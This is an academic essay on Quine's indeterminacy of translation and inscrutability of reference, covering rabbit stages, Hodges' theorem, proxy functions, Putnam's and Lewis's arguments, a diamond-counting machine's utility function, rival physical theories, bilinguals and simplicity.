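Williams calls two stages counterparts when they are stages of the same persisting thing. A present rabbit stage *x* "was running" if *x* has an earlier counterpart that is running. Evans had objected that a translation in terms of stages cannot handle tense. If a rabbit died while running, it is true that a rabbit was running, but no present stage is a counterpart of the running one. Crispin Wright and Mark Richard answered in 1997 that "a rabbit was running" has two readings. It can mean that some present rabbit was running earlier, which the dead rabbit does not make true.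 It can also mean that at some earlier time there was a rabbit running, and one running stage at that time is enough to make this true.

Counting needs an adjustment too, because a hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday contains infinitely many momentary rabbit stages. The interpreter has to count counterparts as one, much as in the translation of "mek" above. "John read War and Peace yesterday" is harder, because there is no instant at which John read the whole book. Williams handles this by letting some predicates apply to a stage relative to a stretch of time.

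The parts interpretation needs another relation, which connects parts of the same thing at one time. "White" is then true of a part if that part and its counterparts together have a white outer surface. The noun determines which parts are counterparts. In "white rabbit" they are all the parts of the rabbit, and in "white ear" only the parts of the ear. This answers Evans, because the white foot no longer makes the brown rabbit white. But then a small part of a white ear on a black rabbit is white considered as part of an ear and not white considered as part of a rabbit.

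This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose a sculptor made a statue 35 years ago from clay that is millions of years old. Someone who thinks the statue and the clay are the same object has to say that its age depends on whether we think of it as a statue or as clay. Williams argues that the parts interpretation relies on the same kind of shift.

Fodor's example is harder to avoid, because "rabbit" and "ear" would themselves have to change what they are true of depending on the context. It is hard to see what would stop the context from changing halfway through a sentence. Someone who tugged a white ear and said that it was also a mostly black rabbit would then be saying something true, when most of us would hear a pun. Stages avoid this problem because the matching result would be that something is both a statue and a lump of clay, which people readily accept.

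Williams concludes that the case for the stages interpretation looks strong, and that the parts interpretation works well most of the time but clashes with ordinary speech in Fodor's cases. Evans and Fodor therefore seem to have weakened one of Quine's examples without refuting his general point. But Williams covers only part of English, and doubts that these interpretations can match the usual one on every sentence. So nobody has shown that a further adjustment is always available for stages or parts. A different method, which uses a mapping to reinterpret every object at once, does guarantee a match.

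### Does sentence structure leave only one manual?

Evans and Fodor tried to rule out particular translations. In *Compositionality, Context, Categories and the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2004), Werning argued more ambitiously that once the linguist has translated the observation sentences and chosen a grammar, there is only one way to assign meanings to the words in those sentences. His argument began a dispute in the journal *Erkenntnis*.

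It uses a theorem by the logician Wilfrid Hodges and assumes three principles about meaning:

- Compositionality: the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.
- The context principle: two expressions have the same meaning exactly when swapping one for the other never changes the meaning of a larger expression.
- The category principle: swapping expressions with the same meaning never turns sense into nonsense. By this test "likely" and "probable" differ in meaning, because "Alex is likely to leave" makes sense and "Alex is probable to leave" does not.

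Let *X* be a set of expressions such that every expression of the language is part of some member of *X*. Suppose each member of *X* has a meaning, and these meanings satisfy compositionality and the category principle. According to the theorem, there is then exactly one way, up to isomorphism, to extend the assignment to the whole language so that all three principles hold. "Up to isomorphism" means that the theorem determines which expressions have the same meaning, but not what any of them means.

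Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, describes a tiny language with two names, *a* and *b*, two predicates, *P* and *Q*, and four sentences. *Pa* and *Pb* both mean an apple in a bowl, while *Qa* and *Qb* both mean a pear. The names are synonyms because swapping them never changes the meaning of a sentence, but the predicates are not, because swapping them does.

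Werning takes *X* to be the set of observation sentences, with their stimulus meanings, and applies the theorem to all the words in them. This vocabulary could be large, and theoretical words are not automatically excluded, since Quine said that a scientist's "Lo, H2O" can be an observation sentence.

Even if the argument works, it does not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or rabbit stages. The theorem settles only which village words are synonyms, and the two manuals above can agree completely about that. Werning accepts this and does not challenge the inscrutability of reference. He claims only that little else remains of the indeterminacy thesis, and suggests that meanings are patterns of nerve activity. Kupffer objects that the theorem gives no reason to prefer nerve activity, since one could equally well assign each word a piece of fruit, provided that synonyms, and only synonyms,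 got the same one.

Leitgeb (2005), in *Hodges' Theorem Does Not Account for Determinacy of Translation*, disputed two of Werning's premises. According to Kupffer's summary, Leitgeb argued that Quine equated the meaning of an observation sentence with its stimulus meaning only when the sentence is taken as a whole, whereas Werning has to divide it into words. Kupffer replies that one can know how a sentence divides into words and still consider the meaning of the whole. Leitgeb also showed that Werning's version of the context principle leads to contradictions, because two expressions can be synonymous for one set of sentences *X* and not for another. Kupffer avoids the contradiction by treating synonymy as relative to the chosen set.

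But after this repair, Werning can no longer draw the conclusion he wanted. Suppose the villagers also have a word "tovu", and swapping it with "gavagai" never changes the stimulus meaning of an observation sentence. The two words are then synonyms within observation sentences. But the villagers might accept a sentence about how the first tovu came into the world and reject the same sentence about the first gavagai. So observation sentences alone do not determine whether the words are synonyms in the whole language. Werning could stipulate that only observation sentences count, but Kupffer sees no reason for Quine to accept that. Quine thought that a word's meaning depended on its use throughout the language.

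Kupffer then uses the same approach to argue for indeterminacy from two assumptions. The first is that the stimulus meanings of observation sentences are the only facts about meaning. The second is that any pattern of synonymy consistent with those facts and with the context principle is acceptable. Swapping "Bachelors are unmarried men" and "Bachelors are bachelors" for each other inside an observation sentence apparently never changes its stimulus meaning. Some acceptable patterns therefore make the two sentences synonymous and others do not, so there is no fact about whether they mean the same. A critic who thinks there are other facts about meaning will reject the first assumption. That assumption is also narrower than Quine's own view of the evidence, which included the sentences that people accept whatever the stimulation. However, this extra evidence would not obviously separate the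 pair, since English speakers accept both sentences.

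## Reinterpreting every object at once: proxy functions and what an agent values

Quine later found a way to reinterpret a whole language without repairing it one sentence at a time. It uses a proxy function, a one-to-one mapping *f* that assigns each object some object as its proxy. The interpreter then changes all the names and predicates together:

- A name that used to refer to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*).
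- A predicate that used to be true of *x* is now true of *f*(*x*).

*Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds, 1994) quotes a passage in which Quine explained that if "*Px*" originally meant that *x* is a *P*, it now means that *x* is *f* of a *P*. Predicates that relate two or more things work the same way. The speakers' sentences stay the same, "letter for letter".

### Why every sentence keeps its truth value

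Suppose a world contains only three objects: a rabbit named Flop, a dog named Rex and a stone named Pebble. Flop and Rex are furry, and Rex is chasing Flop. Let *f* map the rabbit to the dog, the dog to the stone and the stone to the rabbit.

| Expression | Old interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flop" | the rabbit | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the stone |
| "Pebble" | the stone | the rabbit |
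| "is furry" | true of the rabbit and the dog | true of the dog and the stone |
| "is chasing" | relates the dog to the rabbit | relates the stone to the dog |

"Flop is furry" was true because "Flop" referred to the rabbit and "is furry" was true of the rabbit. It is still true, because "Flop" now refers to the dog and "is furry" is true of the dog. "Pebble is furry" is still false, because "Pebble" now refers to the rabbit and "is furry" is no longer true of the rabbit. "Rex is chasing Flop" is still true, because "is chasing" now relates the stone to the dog.

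We prove this for every sentence by showing that any predicate, however complex, is true of given objects under the old interpretation exactly when it is true of their proxies under the new one.

1. For simple predicates, this follows from the definition. It also holds for "is the same as", because *f* is one-to-one, so *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are the same object only if *x* and *y* are.
2. Adding "not", "and" or "or" makes no difference, because the truth value of the result depends only on the truth values of the parts.
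3. If "Something is *A*" was true, then *A* was true of some object *x*. *A* is now true of *f*(*x*), so the sentence is still true. If it is true now, then *A* is true of some object, which must be the proxy of an object that *A* used to be true of. "Everything is *A*" just means that nothing is not *A*.

Since each name refers to the proxy of whatever it used to refer to, every sentence keeps its truth value.

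The proof so far covers only the actual situation. But "It's raining" is true in some situations and false in others, and a correct interpretation has to get its truth value right in all of them. *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005) therefore applies *f* separately in each possible situation, as Hilary Putnam had done, and the proof works in each one.

### Complements and shadows

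In Quine's example, the proxy of a physical object is its cosmic complement, the rest of the physical universe. The course handout *Ontological relativity II* (2019) applies this to "Harry is tall". "Harry" now refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" is true of the complements of tall things. If Harry is tall, the sentence is still true. Davidson suggested mapping each thing to its shadow instead, which works if we pretend that everything always has exactly one shadow of its own.

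With a suitable mapping, any name can refer to anything. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, makes "Asa" refer to Beth by swapping the two people and leaving everything else unchanged. The same method would let "Aristotle" refer to a small furry creature on Alpha Centauri. One could apply it to one's own language as well as to a foreign one.

A proxy function gives each rabbit only one proxy, so it cannot map a rabbit to all of its undetached parts. Translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" therefore also required changing the translation of the word for "the same", and Evans and Fodor could look for sentences in which such changes failed. A proxy function does not change how "the same", "two" and the plural are translated. Nimtz thinks this explains why Quine all but abandoned his earlier argument.

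The proof does not support Quine's bolder thesis that whole sentences can have conflicting translations. A linguist who accepts the proof can still translate "Gavagai" as "Rabbit", and will be unsure only about what the words in either sentence refer to.

### Do the links to stimulation survive?

Quine said that observation sentences would keep their links to the same stimulations and that the logical connections among sentences would not change. Reynolds disputes both claims. Suppose *f* maps London to Mount Everest, Mount Everest to the moon and the moon to London. In ordinary English, the new interpretation of "London is foggy" is "Mount Everest is the proxy of a foggy place." If London were obviously foggy but you had strong evidence that Mount Everest had never existed, you would agree to "London is foggy" but not to the longer sentence.

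One could repair this by making London its own proxy if there is no Mount Everest. But Reynolds also objects that the two sentences have different logical connections. From the longer sentence, people would infer that both London and its proxy exist, whereas "London is foggy" supports only the inference that London exists.

These objections show that the longer sentence is a poor translation. But Reynolds reports a suggestion by the philosopher Alexander George that weakens the point about inferences. The extra inferences would appear even if *f* mapped everything to itself and no word changed its reference. They seem to come from the wording of the longer sentence, which the speakers never use.

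Reynolds answers that this still undermines Quine's argument, because Quine started from the claim that evidence cannot separate the translations and inferred that it cannot settle reference. That is a fair criticism of how Quine argued, but it doesn't give us evidence for the ordinary interpretation. As Williams points out, if people agree to "Asa runs" whenever Asa runs, they also agree to it whenever Asa's proxy is the proxy of someone who runs. An interpreter could start from either description of when they agree.

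Nimtz argues that Quine overlooked how closely speech depends on particular parts of a scene. A hiker who runs away shouting "A tiger!" is reacting to the place where the tiger is. Nimtz concludes that a tiger's proxy must be in that place, which excludes numbers, shadows and cosmic complements. He also requires the proxies of tigers to all be of one kind, so that "tiger" cannot apply to a whisker today and the tip of a nose tomorrow. The few mappings he finds that meet both requirements include those from things to their surfaces or textures. At worst, then, it would be unclear whether "tiger" refers to tigers, their surfaces or their textures.

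Quine could reply that "There is a tiger" is true in the same situations on every interpretation, so the hiker's shout depends on the tiger being there whichever one we choose. To exclude the complement, Nimtz has to assume that a word refers to something located where the speaker is reacting. Most of us believe that, but the hiker's behaviour does not establish it.

### Putnam's argument and the word "cause"

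Putnam used reinterpretations of this kind for another purpose. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes his example, "A cat is on a mat". If a possible world contains both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" refers there to cherries and "mat" to trees. If it contains a cat on a mat but its trees have no cherries, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. In all other worlds, they refer to things that make the sentence false. The sentence therefore keeps its ordinary truth value in every possible world, and Putnam proved that one can construct such examples in general.

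Quine accepted that reference is inscrutable. Putnam found this unacceptable and used it to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory might be false. An ideal theory fits every observation we will ever make and meets all our other standards. Given any consistent theory and the right number of objects, we can interpret the theory's words so that it is true of those objects. If the only requirement on an interpretation is that it makes the theory true, an ideal theory can hardly be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, compares this to a joke about a philosopher who dismisses a counterexample by saying he had intended his words to have no counterexamples.

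Putnam argued that appealing to causes does not rule out the complement interpretation, because a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". On such a theory, "rabbit" refers to rabbits because rabbits, rather than their cosmic complements, cause people to use the word. Suppose we add the sentence "Rabbits cause people to say 'rabbit'" to our theory. The complement interpretation also changes "cause", so that it relates the complements of two things whenever ordinary causation relates the things. The new sentence is true on that interpretation too, so it doesn't rule the interpretation out.

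Lewis thought this reply missed the point. The causal theory requires that reference actually follow causes, and an interpretation doesn't meet that requirement merely by making a sentence about causes true. Similarly, a club that lets only members vote can't comply with its rule by redefining "member" to mean anyone who voted. A sceptic may be able to keep asking forever how the word "cause" got its reference, but the theory could still be true. Reynolds adds that Quine was trying to persuade people who did not yet think proxy interpretations were as good as ordinary ones, and reinterpreting their objections gives them no reason to change their minds.

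I think Lewis wins this exchange with Putnam, but a follower of Quine could still ask why reference should follow ordinary causation instead of the matching relation among proxies.

Putnam argues that our intentions can't settle which interpretation is correct, because they need interpreting as much as our words do. Causes may not settle this either. Whether a tiger and its surface are different causes depends on how finely we divide causes, and Nimtz notes that Quine and Davidson both divided them coarsely.

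Lewis preferred a different requirement. He held that some things and properties are more eligible for reference than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. On his view, the correct interpretation best combines making what we say true with assigning eligible referents, whether or not anyone intends to refer to the eligible things.

That counts against Putnam's mixture of cats and cherries, but less against Quine's original examples, because Lewis thought rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts were at most slightly less eligible than rabbits.

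### An agent that counts diamonds

Davidson assumed that if one theory of what a speaker's words refer to fits all the evidence, so does any theory we get from it by a permutation, a one-to-one reshuffling of the objects. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, finds this far from obvious, because a theory of reference is only one part of a larger theory of the speaker's behaviour. In a simple case, we can check what happens when we also reinterpret the rest of the larger theory, including what the agent wants.

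Suppose a machine looks after a vault. There are three diamonds and three pebbles, and the machine's utility function counts the diamonds in the vault. The machine chooses action *A*, which leaves two diamonds and nothing else in the vault, over action *B*, which leaves one diamond and all three pebbles.

Pair each diamond with a different pebble, and let *f* swap the members of each pair. "Diamond" is then true of the pebbles, and "in the vault" is true of the partner of each stone that is physically in the vault. After *A*, "in the vault" is true of two pebbles, so two things count as "diamonds in the vault". After *B*, it is true of one pebble and three diamonds, so only one thing counts. The machine still chooses *A*, but on this interpretation it values pebbles whose partners are physically in the vault.

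The same holds for any one-to-one mapping. In a state *s*, the old utility *U*(*s*) is the number of objects *x* that are diamonds in the vault. The new utility is the number of their proxies *f*(*x*), which is the same number because no two objects share a proxy. If the machine is unsure what an action *a* will lead to, it can compare expected utilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability of state *s* given action *a*. The reinterpretation changes neither these probabilities nor the utilities, so the machine ranks its actions as before. Its predictions also stay the same, since "Two diamonds will be in the vault" is true in the same situations and confirmed by the same camera images.

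This works only if we reinterpret the utility function and the world model together.

| What we reinterpret | Utility of *A* | Utility of *B* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | *A* |
| Both the model and the utility function | 2 | 1 | *A* |
| Only the utility function | 0 | 3 | *B* |
| Only the model | 0 | 3 | *B* |

If we reinterpret only the utility function, it counts pebbles that are physically in the vault. If we reinterpret only the model, the utility function still counts real diamonds, but the model describes the wrong stones as "in the vault". Either way, *B* gets the higher score.

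Describing a machine differently does not change how it acts, so the last two rows describe a real change only if someone builds the mismatch into the machine, for instance by replacing the code that computes utility with code that uses "diamond" for pebbles. Engineers could do this by accident when they carry a goal over to a different model. If the machine is unchanged, an observer who takes its goal from one interpretation and its beliefs from the other will wrongly predict *B*.

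### Does the difference matter?

A reinterpretation that covers everything seems to make no practical difference. The owner ends up with the same diamonds, and the machine achieves its goal in the same situations. But it creates a problem for our picture of thought. Nimtz points out that if reference is inscrutable, someone who calls Gene Kelly the greatest dancer ever is no more talking about Kelly than about Mount Everest.

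On Lewis's theory of belief and desire, as Elliott explains it in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), we assign contents to a person's inner states to keep track of their causes and effects, much as we assign numbers to temperatures. You can convert a recipe from Celsius to Fahrenheit without spoiling the cake if you use a Fahrenheit oven, but setting a Celsius oven to 350 will burn it. However, Lewis did not think we could choose contents as freely as we choose a temperature scale.

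In *New Work*, Lewis also described a swap that is harder to dismiss. He represented a subject's beliefs and desires by giving each possible world a probability and a value. If the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in two worlds, we can swap both the worlds' probabilities and their values, and the interpretation will still fit everything the subject would do.

Suppose, for example, that in one world the vault holds three diamonds, and in another, three fakes that the machine could never detect. On the ordinary interpretation, the machine gives the diamond world a probability of 0.9 and a value of 3, and the fake world a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. Together they contribute 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 to its expected utility. After the swap, the machine is 90% sure that the stones are fakes, and it wants fakes. The total is still 2.7, so its choices are the same.

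Unlike a proxy function, this swap changes which situations satisfy the machine's goal. An owner who wanted real diamonds would care which interpretation was correct, even though the machine's behaviour could never reveal it. Lewis concluded that an interpretation must both fit the subject's behaviour and rest on assumptions about what it is reasonable for the subject to believe and want.

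## Why Quine says translation lacks facts that physics has

Proxy functions change what words refer to but not the translation of whole sentences, so Quine needed another argument to show that two manuals could translate the same sentence in contradictory ways. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he complained that readers had mistaken the rabbit example for the basis of his thesis and hoped to refute the thesis by solving the example. He wrote that the real basis was "very different, broader and deeper", and he began his argument with physics.

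### From rival theories to rival translations

Quine claimed that physical theory would remain open even if we had a complete list of the true sentences about observable events at every date and place, including events nobody observed. In his view, two theories could contradict each other and both agree with the whole list. He addressed his argument about translation only to readers who already accepted this.

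This example is based on a case in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. According to theory *A*, things stay the same size when you carry them uphill. According to theory *B*, everything, including rulers, people and the mountain, doubles in length with each kilometre of height, and the other laws of physics differ from *A*'s in whatever way hides the change. If *B* is true, every bachelor in a high-flying aeroplane is more than ten feet tall, but nobody could discover this with a ruler, because the ruler has grown too.

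Suppose a translator who believes *A* meets a foreign physicist. The translator can match observation sentences, such as "The beam reaches across the gap", but needs analytical hypotheses for the theoretical words. The main test of those hypotheses is whether the theory they ascribe to the physicist implies the right observation sentences, and both *A* and *B* imply them.

Suppose the physicist uses "dalu" for what people measure by laying rods end to end. Manual A translates it as "length", and Manual B as "length divided by 2^*h*", where *h* is the height in kilometres. The physicist says that a beam has the same dalu in the valley (*h* = 0) as on a mountaintop (*h* = 1).

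| | Manual A | Manual B |
|---|---|---|
| What the physicist claims | A beam is as long on the mountain as in the valley. | A beam is twice as long on the mountain as in the valley. |
| Is the claim true, according to theory *A*? | yes | no |
| Is the claim true, according to theory *B*? | no | yes |

The two translations contradict each other. The translator's own belief in *A* does not settle which to choose, since the foreign physicist may be wrong about physics. This is why Quine said that the indeterminacy of translation is "additional" to the openness of physics. Even after settling on a physical theory, the translator still has to decide which theory to ascribe to the foreigner.

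Manual B is clumsier in this example, and Quine allowed simplicity to guide the choice in such cases. He also imagined a foreigner whose remarks fit neither theory without very cumbersome rules, so that the translator might ascribe a false theory, an obscure one or no coherent theory. But his argument depends on a case in which both manuals are slightly roundabout, in different places, and work about equally well. New experiments would not help the translator choose, because the theories predict the same results. Asking the physicist about theory would not help either, because the physicist would answer in the foreign language and each manual would translate the answers in its own way. The translator would keep whichever manual came to mind first.

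Quine did not prove that such cases exist. Two theories can have the same observable consequences without similar structures, and a manual has to translate the foreigner's sentences systematically. The "dalu" example works only because *B* is *A* with one quantity rescaled.

That makes it easy to object that *A* and *B* are one theory, with the word "length" used in two ways. In *Word and Object*, Quine called this kind of objection "fair enough, apart from its glibness on the topic of meaning". He replied that the conflict is between parts of the theories (or manuals) seen without the wholes, and that it matters because people translate a little at a time and think of each sentence as having its own meaning. But if *A* and *B* are the same theory, a translator choosing between them is not choosing between two opinions about beams. The argument therefore works only if the theories differ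 enough to conflict but are similar enough that one set of foreign sentences can express either.

The extent of the indeterminacy also depends on how much of physics has rival theories. Quine said that readers who found rivals only in the most speculative physics had to accept indeterminacy only there. He himself thought that there were rivals even about ordinary features of ordinary objects. He called this argument "pressing from above".

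"Pressing from below" means starting with the inscrutability of reference and looking for sentences whose truth value depends on what their words refer to. Gilbert Harman found an example in mathematics, where one can define numbers as sets in more than one way. On John von Neumann's definition, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and "3 is a member of 5" is true. On Ernst Zermelo's, each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it, so 5 is {4} and the sentence is false. Harman and Quine both recognised that the example is weak because the sentence has no clear truth value until someone chooses a definition.

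### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that every science goes beyond its evidence. In a passage Quine quotes in *Replies*, Chomsky complained that Quine treated linguists as "not permitted to have a 'tentative theory'", and asked why any of this should cause surprise or concern. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (Peterson 1984) describes critics who similarly accept Quine's thesis but think it harmless, because they take it to be only the underdetermination of theory in linguistics.

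Quine agreed that physics and translation are alike up to a point. A physicist relies on a theory to answer a theoretical question, and a linguist relies on a manual to say what a foreigner meant. In both cases, a rival would have fitted all the evidence equally well. But Quine thought there was no higher standard than physics by which to judge physics, so we may as well take our best theory at face value, including electrons and curved space-time. He held that this theory, together with every other truth about nature, "known and unknown, observable and unobservable, past and future", would still leave the choice between manuals open. He therefore called the indeterminacy of translation "parallel but additional".

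In the example, the whole truth about nature includes whether beams grow as you carry them uphill and everything that happens in the physicist's throat and nerves. On Quine's view, it does not include whether "dalu" means length or length divided by 2^*h*.

Chomsky could answer that this assumes the point in dispute. If linguistics is a natural science, the true theory of the physicist's language is part of the whole truth about nature, and it may well specify what "dalu" means. In other sciences, we accept facts that observations support but don't prove, so Quine needs a reason to reject them in linguistics.

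*Word and Object* contains one attempt to explain the difference. Truth also depends on a background theory, but Quine thought this hardly hampers us because we are always working within some theory, whereas we readily wonder what a foreigner's remark means without having any translation manual in mind. This explains why people overlook the manual's role, but it does not show that there is nothing for the manual to be right about.

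### When do two manuals differ in no fact?

Quine's physicalism suggests a more precise test. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* sets it out using two kinds of equivalence:

- Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence.
- Two accounts are physically equivalent if they are compatible with all the same arrangements of the fundamental states that physics recognises.

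Theories *A* and *B* are empirically equivalent but not physically equivalent, because beams grow in one and not in the other. On this reading of Quine, when two different translation manuals are physically equivalent, there is no fact of the matter about which is correct.

The test is too strict if it covers every possible arrangement of physical states. Suppose one manual translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and another as "undetached rabbit part", and the villagers look puzzled when anyone asks whether something can be both a gavagai and an ear. Both manuals might fit everything the villagers would actually say. But if the villagers had firmly said no, the second manual would not have fit, for the reason Fodor gave. So one possible arrangement of physical states fits the first manual and not the second, and the manuals are not physically equivalent. Quine surely didn't want this to count as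 a fact in favour of "rabbit", since the villagers did not say no.

A weaker test is whether both manuals are compatible with all the actual physical facts. This test suits Quine's argument better, but to apply it we have to know which physical facts bear on meaning, and we can't learn that just from a list of particles. Quine understood physics as whatever science identifies the states involved in everything that happens, so if immaterial souls existed, physics would have to include them. Physicalism therefore does not rule out facts about meaning in advance. We might even become convinced that such a fact exists before we know how it is related to physics, and then look for the connection.

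The same paper argues that the contrast with physics creates a problem for Quine, who famously rejected any sharp distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of their meanings alone, and sentences that also depend on how the world is. Suppose that *I*₁ and *I*₂ are accounts of what a language's words refer to, that no fact favours either, and that we have adopted *I*₁. Consider the sentence "If *I*₂, then *I*₁". To reject it, we would have to accept *I*₂ instead of *I*₁. Since the two accounts do not differ over any fact, this could only be a change in what we mean, not in what we believe about the world, so the sentence seems to be analytic. By contrast, someone who rejects "If *B*, then *A*" has changed their mind about whether beams grow.

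If this argument is right, Quine cannot keep both his contrast between physics and translation and his rejection of analytic truth. The argument doesn't show which he should give up, so someone who never shared his doubts about analytic truth can accept the argument and still believe that translation is indeterminate.

### Kirk and Friedman on the missing step

Robert Kirk objected that Quine's argument from rival theories presupposes its conclusion. The problem is the step from "observations do not settle physical theory" to "the translation of observation sentences does not settle the translation of physical theory". Even if the second claim is true, it leads to indeterminacy only if nothing else helps to settle the translation. Someone who thinks that only the most speculative physics has rivals may also think that ordinary talk about beams and mountains has a definite translation. The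 physicist could then explain the theory in ordinary words, and the explanation might show whether the theory is *A* or *B*. To rule this out, Quine has to assume that the explanation could also have conflicting translations.

That assumption is correct for some pairs of theories. If the physicist explains that dalu is how long a thing really is, manual B can also adjust its translation of "long". But this has to be shown for each pair, and we can't infer it just from a theory's having a rival.

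Friedman (1975), in *Physicalism and the indeterminacy of translation*, questioned whether Quine's conclusion follows from physicalism. Even if every fact about what "dalu" means involves some physical difference, that difference need not affect which observation sentences people accept. Meaning may also depend on physical facts that the translator's questions do not reveal, such as what causes people to use a word or how their brains process it.

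### Two bilinguals and their brains

Quine denied that the translator is missing a hidden fact that brain science might uncover. He thought it reasonable to expect a distinct physical mechanism for every genuinely distinct mental state, but he did not extend this expectation to every distinction people can draw in everyday talk about the mind. He doubted that "really believes *A*" and "really believes *B*" describe genuinely distinct states.

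Quine's main reply to the appeal to brains was that two bilinguals could disagree about which sentences to pair and still use both languages in exactly the same way. Suppose that Ana and Ben both speak English and the physicist's language. Ana pairs the sentence about dalu with "A beam is as long on the mountain as in the valley", and Ben pairs it with "A beam is twice as long on the mountain as in the valley". In Quine's view, a brain scan might show how each of them translates, but not who is right.

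It is hard to see how Ana and Ben could differ only when they translate. Both accept the foreign sentence, so presumably each also accepts the English sentence they pair with it. If they use English in the same way, each must then accept both English sentences, which contradict each other. They could avoid this if they never carried an opinion from one language to the other, or if neither had an opinion about the disputed sentence. Quine allowed translations to have opposite truth values only if no stimulation would encourage anyone to assent to either. With that restriction, the bilingual case covers much less than the case of the foreign physicist, who firmly believes the disputed theory.

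Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, argues that bilinguals whose translations conflict would come to agree. He assumes that people predict each other's actions by imagining what they would do if they accepted the same sentences. When Ben accepts the foreign sentence, Ana will suppose that he accepts her English version of it, and this mistake will probably lead to others. She could avoid mistakes by considering only what he says in one language at a time, but then she would be treating him as two people and wasting half her evidence.

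Darmstadter shows that Ana could not correct the error by learning more of Ben's opinions in a simpler case, where two people speak one language but their brains connect its sentences with different states. Let *B*₁(*S*) be the set of brain states in which someone like Ana accepts the sentence *S*, and *B*₂(*S*) the set in which someone like Ben does. Suppose Ben is in state *b*, which belongs to *B*₂(*S*₁) but not to *B*₁(*S*₁). Ana collects all the sentences he accepts, *S*₁ to *S*ₙ, and works out which states belong to every one of the sets *B*₁(*S*₁) to *B*₁(*S*ₙ). State *b* is missing from the first set, so she will never conclude that Ben is in *b*, however many of his opinions she adds.

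This shows that Ana is wrong about Ben's brain state, but not that she will mispredict what he does. Theories *A* and *B* predict the same measurements, so someone who believes *B* might build a bridge the same way as someone who believes *A*. Ana's clearest mistakes would be about what Ben says in English. Those mistakes may still be enough to make bilinguals adopt a common manual, and Darmstadter claims only that they probably will. But the common manual could be either Ana's or Ben's, and Darmstadter concedes that until bilinguals settle on one, neither English sentence is the real translation. His argument therefore gives translators a reason to keep a manual that bilinguals already share, but leaves Quine's claim about newly discovered languages mostly intact.

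Evidence from the physicist's own brain might be more useful. Suppose a particular mechanism becomes active when English speakers think about length, and the same mechanism becomes active when the physicist thinks about dalu. Most people would take this as good evidence for manual A. Quine did not object to treating beliefs as states of the nervous system, and said that accepting a sentence is a disposition to assent to it, which is itself such a state. But he could say that a brain scan identifies only the state of accepting the foreign sentence, and that calling that state the belief that beams keep their length is another translation.

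Quine's claim that the whole truth about nature would leave translation undetermined relies on his behaviourism about language, which nothing in physics supports. The claim therefore seems to depend on his view of language at least as much as on his view of nature.

### Beliefs and desires

Kirk also pointed out that translators who use different manuals will say different things in English even when they are not translating. One will say, "The physicist believes that beams keep their length", and the other, "The physicist believes that beams grow." Quine had said that his two translators agreed in everything they were disposed to say except translations. In his reply to Harman, he accepted the correction and extended the exception to reports of what people say, believe or want.

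Quine did not think this weakened the thesis. He agreed with Harman that when we report a foreigner's belief in a "that" clause, we have already used a manual to find the English sentence that follows "that". On this view, a belief report relates a person to a sentence, by way of a manual, and not to a proposition that different languages can share. Harman saw that there are such propositions only if there are correct translations, and vice versa. If there were such propositions, a correct translation would be one that expressed the same proposition. If there were always a correct translation, we could define a proposition as a set of sentences that translate one another.

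The philosopher Roderick Chisholm doubted that anyone could explain meaning without mentioning belief. One could object to Quine that belief settles translation, because a word means "rabbit" if its speaker would apply it to all and only the things he believes to be rabbits. Quine replied that we can't say which things a foreigner believes to be rabbits until we have chosen a manual. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano had held that talk of belief and desire cannot be reduced to talk of physical things. Quine agreed, but he concluded that such talk has no place in a description of the "true and ultimate structure of reality". He still considered it indispensable in daily life.

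Darmstadter describes an awkward result. If *S* has two correct translations, the belief *S* expresses is the same as the belief each translation expresses. The two translations must then express the same belief, even though one may be true and the other false. Quine concluded that our ordinary idea of belief is mistaken, though one could instead treat this result as a refutation of his thesis.

The same applies to desires. Suppose the physicist wants a beam on the mountain to have the same dalu as one in the valley, measures it with a rod and is pleased with the result. A translator who believes theory *A* and uses manual A will report that the physicist wanted two beams of equal length and got them. Using manual B, the same translator will report that the physicist wanted the mountain beam to be twice as long, failed to get it and wrongly believes that the beam is twice as long. Both reports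 fit everything the physicist says and does. On Quine's view, no fact about the physicist makes the first report correct, though almost anyone would prefer it.

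## What simplicity can settle among rival manuals

Most people would choose manual A because "length" is a simpler translation of "dalu" than "length divided by 2^*h*". Scientists also prefer simple theories, and they often take a theory's simplicity as a reason to believe it. Quine relied on simplicity in science and recommended it to translators, but he rejected the conclusion that "dalu" therefore really means length.

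### How simplicity guides science

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simplicity separates two easily confused principles. One is that, other things being equal, it is rational to believe the simpler of two theories. The other is purely methodological and concerns which theory scientists should work with. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity in scientific theories*, finds the practical appeal of simple theories obvious. The puzzle is how simplicity could guide anyone to the truth.

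Quine thought that people rely on simplicity long before they do any science. If you see a dog go behind a shed and a similar dog come out, you must decide whether you saw one dog or two. According to *Word and Object*, people unconsciously choose the answer that gives them fewer objects, slower changes and more regular laws. Scientists do the same more deliberately. They draw the smoothest curve they can through the points on a graph, shift the points a little to allow for measurement error, and may leave a few out and explain them separately. Quine admitted that simplicity is "more easily sensed than described".

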